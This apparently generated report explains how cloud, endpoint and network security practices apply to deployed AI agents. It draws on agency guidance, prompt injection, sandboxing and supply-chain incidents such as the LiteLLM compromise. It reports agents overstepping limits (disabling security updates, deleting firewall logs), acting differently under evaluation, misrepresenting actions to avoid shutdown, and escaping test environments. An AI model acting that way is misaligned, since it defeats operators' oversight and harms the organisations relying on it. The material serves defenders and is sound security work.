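# Applying cloud, endpoint and network security practices to deployed AI systems

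## What a deployed AI system consists of and which security practices are in question

A deployed AI system is an AI model in use, together with the software, data, tools, accounts and machines it runs on. Most organisations that run one also run other systems, such as cloud services, staff laptops, servers and office networks, and already have security practices for them. The AI system usually sits on the same machines and networks, so whether those practices also protect it is a practical question.

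Government agencies mostly agree that existing security practices apply to AI systems, but with growing reservations. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the US National Security Agency and six partner agencies across five countries, extends the security requirements for ordinary IT environments to AI systems and classes models as software. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies in those countries, still treats AI systems as fundamentally IT systems. But it adds that governance designed for people does not always work for agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through tools.

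An executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), tells federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" or "SI". The order's full text, reproduced in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines SI as whatever US law already covers as artificial intelligence, so for now both terms refer to the same systems. Older documents still use "AI". One renamed project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adapts NIST's existing catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI system, including agents. This report uses "AI" except in official names.

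### One request through a support agent

A retailer might deploy a support agent that reads customer messages, searches company documents, queries an order database and issues small refunds. A customer writes that the kettle in order 4471 arrived cracked and asks for a refund.

The message first reaches a gateway, a program at the edge of the company's systems that checks who is calling and limits how many requests each caller may send. The gateway passes accepted requests to another program, called the harness, which assembles the prompt, the complete text that the model will receive. The prompt is a single block of text containing the company's standing instructions (refund damaged goods up to $50, hand anything larger to a person), a description of each tool, and the customer's message.

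The harness sends the prompt to the serving stack, the software and hardware that load a model and answer requests to it. The stack keeps the model's weights, the file of learned numbers that defines the model, in its processors' memory. Anyone who copies this file has the model and, as the NSA points out, the product of the computing power, training data and algorithmic work that went into it. The stack splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the weights to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation.

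The model's first output is a short structured line that names the document-search tool and a search phrase. The model has no connection to the document store, so the harness reads the line, runs the search, adds the passages it finds to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back through the serving stack. The second output names the order database and the number 4471.

The harness needs a credential, a key or token, to prove to the database which account is making the query. The account belongs to the agent rather than a person, so it is a non-human identity. According to ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, such identities in AI systems include service accounts, certificates and keys for APIs, the interfaces through which one program calls another.

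The database returns a record of a $34 kettle delivered on Tuesday. On the next pass, the model outputs the name of the refund tool and the amount, and the harness calls the payment service, which moves the money. A last pass produces the reply to the customer. The gateway, harness, serving stack and database each write logs during this process. ISACA recommends logging prompts, retrieved documents, outputs and tool calls as security events, none of which appear in an ordinary web-server log of addresses and times.

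The model produced only text, and conventional software carried out every action. The company can therefore set limits at several points in that software. For example, the payment service can reject any refund above $50, whatever the model outputs.

### Three ways to deploy

Who controls these components depends on where the model and the harness run. The simplest arrangement is to call a model operated by a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The harness sends each prompt over the internet and gets text back. The retailer never holds the weights and cannot inspect or patch the serving stack, but it controls its own gateway, the standing instructions, the documents, the tools and the credentials, including the key for the provider's service. Prompts leave the retailer's systems, along with any customer data they contain.

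A company can also download a model whose developer publishes the weights and run it in its own cloud account, on servers rented from a host such as Amazon or Microsoft. The company is then responsible for the weights file and the serving stack as well, while the host remains responsible for the buildings, the hardware and the software that divides one physical machine among several customers. The NSA's guidance fits this case best because it is meant for organisations that run externally developed AI on their own premises or in a private cloud, and excludes those that merely use a system someone else has deployed. Cloud hosts also sell access to providers' models from inside the customer's account. The customer then sets permissions and logging but never handles the weights, so in terms of control this is still calling a provider's model.

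Employees can install agents on their machines without any decision by the security department. A programmer might install a coding assistant, or a member of the retailer's support staff might install an agent that works through the ticket queue in her browser. The harness and tools run on the laptop, where they can reach her files, saved passwords and logged-in sessions, while the model usually runs at a provider. The company controls this system only as far as it controls the laptop. Because the agent acts through her account, its queries to the order database are hard to distinguish from hers.

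| Component | Calling a provider's model | Own cloud account | Employee's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Organisation, for its own; provider, in front of the model | Organisation | Usually only the provider's |
| Serving stack | Provider | Organisation, on the host's hardware | Usually the provider |
| Weights | Provider | Organisation holds a copy | Usually the provider |
| Standing instructions in the prompt | Organisation | Organisation | Employee and the agent's maker |
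| Retrieved documents | Organisation picks the sources | Organisation picks the sources | Any file or page the employee can open |
| Tools | Organisation | Organisation | Employee, within company rules for the laptop |
| Credentials | Organisation | Organisation | Often the employee's own |
| Logs | Organisation and provider each hold some | Organisation, with some at the host | Laptop and provider |

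Responsibility for a component depends partly on who controls it and partly on contracts and law, which divide duties among the provider, the host and the deployer (the organisation that puts the model to use).

### Cloud, endpoint and network practices

Cloud security covers services that an organisation rents and uses over the internet. It consists largely of configuring who can reach each service, limiting what each account may do, and encrypting data so that it is useless to anyone without the key. A configuration mistake can expose data without any attack. On 13 May 2026, an automated tool from the company GitGuardian found just under a gigabyte of data in a public repository on GitHub, a cloud service where programmers store code. According to Security Management's *CISA Shares Lessons Learned from Own Data Breach*, the data appeared to include sensitive information from the US Cybersecurity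 and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

Endpoint security protects individual machines, such as laptops and servers. It starts with an inventory, because nobody can update a machine they have forgotten. It also includes prompt updates and endpoint detection and response (EDR), which is software that records activity on a machine, flags suspicious behaviour and can disconnect the machine from the network. Updates and EDR both failed to protect a US federal agency in 2024. GeoServer, a program for publishing map data, had a flaw that let outsiders run their own commands on the server. Its developers released a patch on 30 June. According to CISA's findings, as quoted by the security company Anvilogic, attackers used the flaw to enter the agency's network on 11 July and went unnoticed for three weeks. The EDR software had flagged one of their tools on 15 July, but nobody at the agency saw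 the alert, and a public web server had no endpoint protection.

CISA concluded that the agency had patched too slowly and had not reviewed its alerts continuously. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Federal Agency Compromised Via GeoServer Exploit, CISA Reveals* reports that CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities under active attack four days after the first break-in. The official patching period was still running when the attackers took a second server on 24 July.

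Network security governs which machines may connect to which. Segmentation divides a network into zones and allows only named connections between them. Egress control limits which outside destinations a system may reach and how much it may send. For example, a water company could segment its network so that office computers have no route to the pump controllers, and use egress control so that the controllers can send data only to one maintenance server. After a search for intruders, CISA (2025) recommended barring routes into industrial-control networks and collecting logs in a separate central place, where an intruder cannot tamper with them.

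Least privilege and zero trust are principles common to all of this work. Least privilege means giving each user or program only the access its task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a calendar bot that violates this principle because it can read everyone's meetings when it needs only its user's. Zero trust means checking each request individually, wherever in the network it comes from. According to ISACA's summary of NIST's account, zero trust moves security away from a fixed perimeter, inside which older designs trusted most traffic.

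The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical company that fails to apply these practices to an agent that sorts support tickets and looks up customer accounts. The company adds a scheduling component from another supplier without properly reviewing its permissions, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. Because the agent keeps relying on stored authorisation decisions, the attacker can use account functions that should require a fresh check each time. Poor segmentation then lets the attacker move to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The attack would work even if the model behaved perfectly, because it exploits faults that security staff would recognise from systems without AI: excessive access, authorisation that is not rechecked for each request, and poor segmentation.

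### What the practices take for granted

These practices grew up around programs that people write line by line, and they rest on four assumptions about such programs.

One is that software does what its code says. A tester who gives a payment program the same input twice expects the same result, and a reviewer can read the code to find out why. If the results differ, engineers treat it as a bug. With a language model, the code mostly describes how to do arithmetic with the weights. The model's behaviour comes from those weights, which nobody wrote by hand, and the serving stack often picks the next token partly at random. The Australian Signals Directorate observes that identical-looking prompts can lead an agent to different actions, because of this randomness or because something in the context or environment has changed. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of how the support agent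 will behave later than it would be for the payment program.

Security practice also assumes that instructions are separate from data. In SQL injection, a long-standing database problem, an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page and the database executes it. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the user's text, so that the database engine can never run the text as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that current language models have no equivalent protection because they don't distinguish instructions from data and only predict the next token from the text so far. This leaves them open to prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in a model's input and the model follows it as an instruction.

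Patching also assumes that someone can find a flaw and fix it. The GeoServer flaw had a catalogue number and a patch that any owner of the software could install, and flaws in a gateway or a serving stack can be catalogued and patched in the same way. David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be completely fixed, and he advises designers to make attacks less likely and less damaging. He bases this judgement on how current models work and does not claim to have proved it.

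Finally, the practices assume that a program does not look for ways around its limits. A spreadsheet program without permission to open a folder shows an error message and stops. People probe for gaps, sometimes through hijacked programs, but the program itself has no goal that a gap would serve. An agent does have a goal, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may bypass their system-level instructions to reach an objective. In its hypothetical example, an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime disables security updates because they require restarts. The guidance gives no figure for how often such things happen.

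The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026, chiefly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. The agencies recommend building controls on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. They also introduced the term "SI control incident" for significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the limits its operator set. The term excludes actions that result from prompt injection, because an attacker instructed them. The retailer's support agent could issue a wrongful refund because a customer's message contained a hidden command or, with no attacker involved, because a refund was the quickest way to close the ticket.

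## Three views on how to secure AI systems

Security agencies, standards bodies and vendors propose three ways to protect AI systems from attackers and prevent the systems from taking harmful actions that nobody instructed. Some favour extension, which means bringing AI systems into the organisation's existing security programme. Others favour AI-specific controls for prompts, model behaviour and reasoning, which existing tools do not inspect. A third group favours containment. They treat the agent as untrusted and put limits in the software around the model, where the model should not be able to change them.

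### Extending existing security

Supporters of extension point out that an AI system is mostly ordinary software. The NSA and its partners wrote in 2024 that "models are software" and can contain vulnerabilities or malicious code like any other program. An attacker with a stolen password for the retailer's order database can copy the customer records without sending the model a prompt, so a better-behaved model would not prevent the theft.

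Extension also uses staff and routines that organisations already have. The NSA recommends that whoever is responsible for an organisation's cybersecurity should also be responsible for the cybersecurity of its AI systems. A team outside the IT department that wants to deploy a model should work with that department to confirm that the servers and networks meet the organisation's standards. A separate AI security team would need its own inventory, alerts and on-call staff, and responsibility for an attack that began in the database and ended in the agent would be split between the two teams.

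Most of the measures in the 2024 guidance would be familiar to anyone who runs servers. The agencies recommend separating the model from the rest of the server by running it in a hardened container or virtual machine. They also recommend allowing only approved network connections and checking digital signatures on model files. Some of the advice is specific to AI, such as fully evaluating a new version of a model for accuracy and security before using it. The agencies treat prompt injection as one kind of malicious input, a risk organisations can reduce by validating and cleaning whatever reaches the system.

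The agencies kept this position in their guidance on AI agents. In that guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to handle AI security within their established frameworks, not as a standalone discipline. They argue that AI systems face many of the same threats as other IT, and that AI risk becomes harder to separate from other risk as organisations build AI into more of their work. They also expect an agent's autonomy to amplify conventional risks, which makes conventional precautions more important. An appendix lists security work to complete before deploying any agent, including strong authentication, credentials that expire when a job ends, and tested incident response plans.

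The agencies sort the risks of agents into five groups and illustrate them with hypothetical cases. The table pairs each case with precautions the agencies recommend, most of which security staff would recognise.

| Risk group | Hypothetical case | Familiar precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege: an agent has more access than its task needs | A procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that it uses, then changes contracts and approves payments under the agent's identity. | Limit permissions to the task and audit them regularly |
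| Design and configuration: the builders chose or connected components badly | The ticket-sorting agent relies on a scheduling component whose permissions nobody properly reviewed. | Recheck authorisation for every request; segment the network |
| Behaviour: an agent acts in ways its operator did not intend | An insider asks an update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, although the insider is outside the privileged IT group. | Deny agents write access to logs; hold deletion requests for human review |
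| Structure: faults spread between connected agents | A coordination flaw makes agents pass vague tasks back and forth until systems strain. Agents accept each other's false results, and one of them selects a malicious tool. | Limit the rate of requests; allow only approved tools |
| Accountability: nobody can trace a decision | Several agents jointly approve a payment that turns out to be wrong. Their scattered logs do not reveal which one caused the error. | Keep one audit log for all agents; assign responsibility for errors in advance |

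Existing practice offers at least a partial remedy in every row, which is good evidence for extension. However, the agencies invented the cases to illustrate the risks and do not count real breaches that followed each pattern. The behaviour group also includes risks with no close counterpart in ordinary software, such as the agencies' warning that agents may act differently when someone is evaluating them or misrepresent their actions to avoid a shutdown.

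### How NIST adapts an existing control

NIST's overlay project is the most detailed attempt to extend existing security practices to AI systems. Each control in the SP 800-53 catalogue has a requirement, often with blanks for the organisation to fill in, and a discussion of how to apply it. An overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system and adjusts them. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* justifies the approach by arguing that these controls manage AI risk by "methods similar to those required for any type of software".

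In January 2026, NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of an overlay for predictive AI, which uses past data to forecast events such as machine failures or a job applicant's success. NIST starts with its own list of known attacks on machine learning and matches each attack to controls in the catalogue. It then identifies the controls that the organisation should already have, assuming it has put in place the "moderate" baseline, a standard set of controls for systems whose failure would do serious but not catastrophic harm. Finally, NIST tailors the controls to predictive AI.

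The control AC-06, least privilege, is an example of this tailoring. Its entry places it in the moderate baseline, so the organisation should already apply it to its staff and servers. The entry lists the control as relevant from a model's training through to its maintenance, on the assumption that the AI system can use the organisation's existing identity management. For predictive AI, it adds that the organisation should work out the minimum access for models and data pipelines as well as for people, and should include non-human identities such as agents. The organisation should consider giving separate identities to the training pipeline, the service that answers requests and the program that monitors the model. Each service account should have access only to specified datasets, model files and computing resources. The entry also gives the catalogue numbers of two attacks that the control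 helps to prevent.

For example, a retailer that uses a model to forecast returns could let its monitoring program read the forecasts but not alter the sales records used for training. An attacker who took over the monitoring program could not then use it to corrupt the next version of the model.

The outline covers eleven sample controls, including AC-06, and changes none of their requirements. It adds only a new discussion to ten of them. For the other, on vulnerability scanning, it also recommends scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals that depend on risk. Six of the eleven controls are outside the moderate baseline, so organisations following the overlay would do more than that baseline requires, but all six come from the existing catalogue.

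This strongly supports extension for predictive AI. Agents are a harder test. In the outline's entry on malicious code, NIST recommends checking incoming data for system commands, much as tools identify SQL injection. That could work for a model that takes sensor readings, because a reading should never contain a command. But the support agent's input is free text, in which a customer's request and an attacker's instruction can look alike, and the model has no built-in way to separate them. NIST asked reviewers whether the overlays need controls that the catalogue does not contain.

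The overlay for agents will not be ready soon. NIST planned five volumes, with agents last, and intended to release drafts of the first two by the end of June 2026. But the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed no draft newer than the January outline when NIST updated it on 20 October. NIST aimed to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. Until then, a retailer that deploys a support agent has to adapt the catalogue on its own.

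### Controls made for AI

Some critics think general security advice leaves out what matters most about agents. Information Security Buzz quotes a commentator named Swift, who complains that a blog post by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) listed "legacy security best practices" and not practices specific to agents. Swift says builders commonly fail to treat a model's output as untrusted input. The harness passes each output to the next step, so an error or a planted instruction in one output can affect everything that follows. For instance, when the support agent's model outputs an order number, the harness should check that the order belongs to the customer who wrote the message.

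Swift sees parallels with older flaws in which programs trusted whatever a user typed, so the rule he proposes is an old one applied in a new place. The broader argument for AI-specific controls is that conventional tools cannot inspect an agent's prompts, behaviour or reasoning, and its safety depends on all three.

A firewall can check that a customer's message came through a permitted connection, and a gateway can check that the sender has an account, but neither can detect whether the message contains an instruction aimed at the model. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore recommends filters for prompt injection, analysis of the text's meaning, and prompts that clearly rank instructions by priority. It also recommends that tool descriptions follow a standard format without persuasive language, because agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. Conventional reviewers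 would examine a tool's code and permissions but would have little reason to examine how persuasive its description is.

Behaviour needs different tests because the same input can lead to different actions. If the support agent issues a wrongful refund in 1% of runs, a single test will probably miss the fault, but 300 independent runs have about a 95% chance of revealing it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends generating several responses to the same prompt to reveal the full range of an agent's behaviour, and testing with different tools, levels of autonomy and timing. It also suggests training agents in simulated environments, where harmful actions do no real damage.

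The third object is the reasoning that leads to an action. When the update agent deletes the firewall logs, an access log records a permitted deletion by a valid account. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends recording the agent's prompts, internal reasoning and decisions as well as its tool calls, and flagging any mismatch between its stated intentions and its behaviour. It also advises comparing the agent's current objective with the approved one before the agent acts. A reviewer might then notice that an instruction to install a patch had become an instruction to delete records.

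Some of this work is becoming a specialism. According to Professional Security, the non-profit CREST has launched a standard and accreditation for companies that test the security of generative AI. CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, says members asked for it because their clients wanted evidence of competence in AI testing. This demand shows that buyers see AI testing as a separate skill, but it is not evidence that the tests prevent breaches.

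AI-specific controls are not yet reliable enough to use alone, which is their main weakness. The Australian Signals Directorate expects input controls to only partly mitigate many common risks. It also warns that reliably validating an agent's security is nearly impossible because many evaluation methods are sensitive to minor changes in wording and capture only some real conditions. If agents behave differently under evaluation, even 300 clean runs could wrongly suggest that they are secure. These problems are reasons both to improve the controls and to limit the damage when they fail.

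### Containing the agent

The NCSC published the fullest case for containment on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models and agents acted in unsanctioned or unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes the advice as interim until the NCSC and its partners finish formal guidance. The advice applies mainly to organisations whose agents will have a lot of autonomy. The NCSC warns them not to rely solely on safeguards inside a model or an agent framework, because people or agents may bypass these safeguards, and the safeguards may be too weak where the stakes are high.

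Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC wants organisations to start by deciding how much autonomy the task needs and how much risk they will accept. They should then write down what the agent may do, what it must never do, and which networks and services it can reach directly or indirectly. Instructions should be clear, and the NCSC suggests repeating critical ones because the system may compress earlier text during a long task, which can remove a constraint. The NCSC also tells organisations to back prompts up with technical and operational controls.

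The main technical control is a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can read, change or contact. The NCSC advises organisations to run every agent in one, deny network connections by default where possible, and permit only those the task requires. Its four-level scale for network restrictions runs from an agent that can connect to anything to one that has no external network access and uses a locally hosted model. A similar scale for computing runs from an agent that shares a machine with other work, without isolation, to one on separate dedicated hardware.

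If the retailer's support agent called a provider's model, it could not reach the top of the network scale, because each prompt would have to leave the company. The security team could still allow the agent to connect only to the document store, the order database, the payment service and the provider. If the model then followed an injected instruction to send customer records to another address, the connection would be blocked at the network boundary.

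The NCSC advises giving each agent its own identity, only the permissions it needs, and credentials with the shortest practical lifetime. An organisation can also route the agent's requests through a proxy, a program that relays them and adds the credential, so that the agent can use a service without access to the credential.

How closely people should supervise an AI system depends on the harm it could do. Turner reports that the NCSC distinguishes between systems that need human approval before each action, systems that people watch and can intervene in, and systems that run without human review. For higher-risk uses, it recommends real-time monitoring and oversight by named individuals or groups. Organisations might first run experiments during office hours, when more staff are available, and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. They should also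 be able to "pull the plug" immediately. Stopping the agent's own process may not be enough, so staff also need to be able to cut its network access and its link to the model.

Harshil Parikh of the software-security company Checkmarx, quoted in Professional Security, compares deploying an agent to taking on a user who works nights and weekends and never asks permission. He says the controls the NCSC implies "mostly live outside the model". This helps the retailer because its security team can check a network rule or a refund limit without understanding the model.

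Containment also has limits. The NCSC warns that agents could find and exploit weaknesses in the sandbox, and recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of their configuration. Harm can also come from actions that the sandbox permits. A $34 refund for an undamaged kettle is below the $50 limit, uses the correct credential and goes through an approved service. That limit would allow up to $50,000 in wrongful refunds on a day with 1,000 tickets, unless the payment service also capped the daily total. A stricter sandbox would not help the company tell wrongful refunds from proper ones.

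Many organisations also seem to lack the human oversight of risky actions that they say they want. Andrew Bolster of Black Duck, another security company, told the same outlet that 84% of teams want a human to check an agent's output before it reaches production systems. Only 30% have a formally governed process for AI coding tools in general. The figures are the company's own and measure two different things.

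### Where the views overlap

The NCSC has at different times argued for parts of all three views. David C's December 2025 post for the NCSC on prompt injection supplies a premise of the case for AI-specific controls. The NCSC then helped write the May 2026 guidance. In its accompanying post, which New Business reprinted, it advised organisations to apply established security controls to agents from the outset. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* quotes the post's advice to start small and reports that the post also asked organisations to plan for loss of control. The August advice developed the concern about loss of control.

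These positions are compatible because containment relies mostly on tools that existed before agents, such as sandboxes, lists of approved connections and short-lived credentials. An organisation uses these tools chiefly to protect the AI system from attackers under extension, and to protect everything else from the AI system under containment, including when no attacker is present.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners combine the three views in one document. They want organisations to handle AI security within existing frameworks, monitor an agent's reasoning, and set constraints that agents cannot override. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks, to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency. All of this guidance sets the same minimum of narrow access, good logs, human approval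 for serious actions and a gradual start.

The three views lead an organisation with limited money and staff to different first steps. Suppose the retailer discovers that a hidden command in a customer's message has caused a wrongful refund. A team that favoured extension might begin by reviewing the agent's permissions and how the message passed through the gateway. A team that favoured AI-specific controls might add an injection filter and test the model against similar messages. A team that favoured containment might require a person to approve every refund above $20 until it understood the fault. A large company could do all of these within a week, but a small one would have to choose which to do first.

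### Where the views part

The best order depends partly on where failures start. Extending existing security practices makes most sense if most failures begin with stolen passwords, excessive permissions and unpatched servers. AI-specific controls matter more if attackers mainly exploit how models read text, and containment matters more if agents often cause harm uninstructed. Single incidents rarely settle which order is best because they tend to have several causes. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported that models in one of its cyber evaluations had accessed GitHub, and described the episode as its clearest real-world sign so far of risks around autonomy and deception without specific prompting. But AISI had also deliberately permitted internet access and switched off the providers' cyber classifiers, which are meant to catch dangerous requests, so both the models'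 behaviour and the test's configuration contributed. Counts of incidents by cause, from ordinary deployments as well as laboratories, would be better evidence.

The views also imply different answers on whether a model can be patched. The NSA recommends preparing to return to the last good version if an update causes trouble, as organisations do with other software. This works when the update introduced the fault, but it does not help with prompt injection if every available version has the same weakness, as David C's argument suggests. Retraining or reconfiguring a model can also have unintended effects on its behaviour. NIST warns in its outline for predictive AI that minor configuration changes can significantly alter what a model does. A dependable fix for prompt injection would make the case for extension much stronger. Without one, organisations have to choose between better filters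 and tighter limits.

Containment depends most on whether boundaries hold. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that several frontier models escaped their testing environments in 2026 and broke into other companies' networks. The US agencies' October practices assume that agents will keep finding gaps. But AISI says its own case was not an escape, because the models used internet access that the testers had given them. An organisation needs a stronger boundary if an agent breaks through one, but if the agent uses a permitted route, the organisation has to decide whether the task needed that route.

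Every approach assumes that monitoring will reveal some failures in time, but the Australian Signals Directorate gives several reasons to doubt this. Agents can work faster than people can follow, their logs are long and repetitive, and some tools act outside the area that the organisation monitors. Reading the agent's reasoning could fill some of these gaps, but agents may misrepresent what they have done, so the agencies recommend independent monitoring systems that compare the agent's reports with the system's own logs. The NCSC recommends keeping agent transcripts alongside records of network traffic and access, in a form that nobody can alter. Neither recommendation comes with figures for how many harmful actions such monitoring detects, or how soon.

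The remaining disagreement is about who is responsible when an agent causes harm. TechRadar quotes Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable, who objects to calling agents "rogue" because he considers it "a dangerous way of deflecting blame". He thinks the word draws attention away from the people who built, configured and released the system. Under extension, responsibility falls to the person already accountable for the organisation's security, and the NCSC asks for named people behind each higher-risk agent. But if a retailer's agent uses a provider's model, these people control the agent's permissions but cannot inspect or change the model. If the provider updates the model and the agent begins to approve false claims, the retailer can lower the refund limit or stop the agent, but only the provider can correct the model.

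## Cloud configuration and the software supply chain

The case for extending existing security practices to AI rests largely on the claim that most failures of AI systems start in the ordinary software around the model. Several well-documented cases fit that claim. In January 2025, researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz examined the publicly accessible systems of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Within minutes they found a database that accepted commands without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys, and an outsider could have taken full control of it. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it. Finding it took no knowledge of language models, and the fix would be the same for any other database exposed this way.

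Six cloud practices address faults of this kind. The table applies each one to the retailer's support agent.

| Practice | What it involves | What it protects in the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Private endpoints | Giving a service an address that only the organisation's own network can reach | The order database, the document store and the gateway's administration page |
| Authentication on every service | Making each service check who is calling, even inside the network | The refund tool, if an intruder is already on the network |
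| Secrets kept out of code and images | Storing keys in a vault, which releases them to approved programs as they run | The key for the model provider and the credential for the payment service |
| Hardened containers | Running each program in an isolated package with few privileges | The rest of the server, if an attacker takes over the harness |
| Timely updates | Installing fixes soon after their release | The gateway, the serving stack and the software that runs the processors |
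| Configuration scanning | Automatically comparing settings with an approved standard | All of these, when someone changes a setting by mistake |

### Open services and exposed keys

Some AI software relies entirely on a private network for its security. Ray, a program that spreads AI work over many machines, accepted jobs by default from anyone who could connect to it. In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers had spent months running their own code on Ray servers that were open to the internet, stealing credentials and mining cryptocurrency. Ray's developers disputed that the lack of authentication was a vulnerability, because they had designed the program for trusted networks, so some vulnerability scanners did not flag it. An organisation could therefore scan its servers and miss the problem unless it also checked which were reachable from the internet.

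Gateways are especially attractive targets because they hold the keys to other services. Microsoft (2026) describes three compromises of AI workloads, one of which probably began at an exposed gateway running LiteLLM, an open-source program that lets an organisation's applications call models from many providers through one interface. The attackers collected secrets from the running gateway, copied data from its database and installed a cryptocurrency miner. Microsoft advises organisations to list every administration page that outsiders can reach, restrict access to those pages, and watch for unexpected programs started by the gateway. If the retailer ran its support agent through such a gateway, an attacker who controlled the gateway could read customers' messages and use the company's account with the model provider.

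An attacker who finds a valid key can use it to access a company's systems without breaking in. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) reports that an employee of the AI company xAI published a key in code on GitHub. The key gave access to at least 60 private or specially adapted models, some of which appeared to have been trained on SpaceX and Tesla data. GitGuardian's scanner alerted the employee on 2 March 2025, but the key still worked on 30 April. The code was removed from GitHub within hours of a further warning to xAI's security team. Deleting the code does not remove copies that other people have already made, so the company also has to revoke the key.

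Keys can also leak through logs. Logging prompts and tool calls, as ISACA advises, helps investigators, but those logs may contain credentials. In March 2026, LiteLLM (2026) disclosed that one of its safety-check features could write customers' API keys in readable form into spending logs and performance records. Anyone with access to those records could have copied the keys. The retailer should remove credentials before it stores a log, and still treat the log store as sensitive.

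RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends a separate token for each application, with access only to the models it needs. If the support agent shared a token with the retailer's sales-forecasting program, revoking it after a leak would stop both.

### Containers and shared processors

A container packages a program with the files it needs and restricts what the program can access on the machine. Containers on the same server still share the core of its operating system. Containers that run AI models usually need access to a graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that does most of a model's arithmetic. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit provides that access by running a setup program with full privileges on the server.

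In July 2025, Wiz disclosed a flaw in this toolkit (CVE-2025-23266). The setup program accepted settings from the container's image, the packaged file from which a container starts. One such setting can tell a program to load an extra library of code. With three lines in the image's build instructions, an attacker could make the setup program load a malicious library from the image with full privileges over the server. NVIDIA rated the flaw 9.0 out of 10 for severity and fixed it in version 1.17.8.

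The danger was greatest on servers that ran containers from several customers, because one customer could have reached the others' data and models. Wiz advises against relying on containers as the only barrier between customers. A virtual machine adds a stronger barrier because it has its own operating system. The NSA also tells organisations to follow hardware vendors' notices and install their patches. If the retailer rents the whole server, it has to update the toolkit itself.

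Isolation can also fail inside the GPU. In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits published *LeftoverLocals*, which showed that some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear a small working memory between programs. Their test program read the leftover data and reconstructed another user's conversation with a language model. On one AMD card, it could recover about 181 megabytes for each question the user asked a model with seven billion weights. The researchers did not find the leak on the NVIDIA cards they tested.

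An attacker who shares a GPU may also be able to damage a model. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated this on an NVIDIA A6000, using a program that read certain memory locations so rapidly that the electrical disturbance changed bits stored nearby. Changing a single bit in one weight reduced an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. Switching on the card's error correction prevents the attack but slows the card somewhat.

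These attacks require the attacker's program to run on the same GPU as the victim's. A customer can rule this out by renting whole GPUs. Some NVIDIA chips can be split into as many as seven partitions, each with its own memory and processing units, which offers more protection than letting customers take turns on the whole chip. The retailer should ask its host which arrangement it is paying for, because all three may appear on the price list as a GPU.

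### When an update carries the attack

Timely updates matter as much for AI software as for GeoServer. LiteLLM (2026) fixed a SQL injection flaw in the part of its gateway that checks callers' keys. It also fixed two flaws that the security company Check Point found. According to Cybernews' *Hackers could steal OpenAI, Anthropic keys through LiteLLM bugs*, one let a user with read-only access take over the gateway, and the other let attackers redirect the gateway's requests to their own server and collect the provider keys. Developers know how to fix flaws like these, but some organisations may not know that they run LiteLLM and need the update, because other AI products include it.

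Updating quickly also carries a risk, because an attacker may have tampered with the update. This happened to LiteLLM twice in 2026. The first attack began with Trivy, a program that scans software for vulnerabilities. Security Affairs' *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* quotes researchers who found that a bot had stolen a Trivy access token on 28 February, and that Trivy's maker had left some access open when it cleaned up after the theft. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that a criminal group called TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March.

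LiteLLM's build script always installed the newest version of Trivy, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. The malicious scanner could therefore read the secrets on LiteLLM's build server, including tokens for publishing to PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python packages. On 24 March, the attackers used these tokens to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM. One contained a file that Python runs every time it starts, even if no program uses LiteLLM. The malware searched each machine for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials and sent them to the attackers.

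PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions in the two hours and 32 minutes between their upload and removal. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for only about 40 minutes. PyPI's longer window fits the download count better, because 40 minutes at PyPI's estimated rate of 1,700 LiteLLM installations a minute would account for only 68,000.

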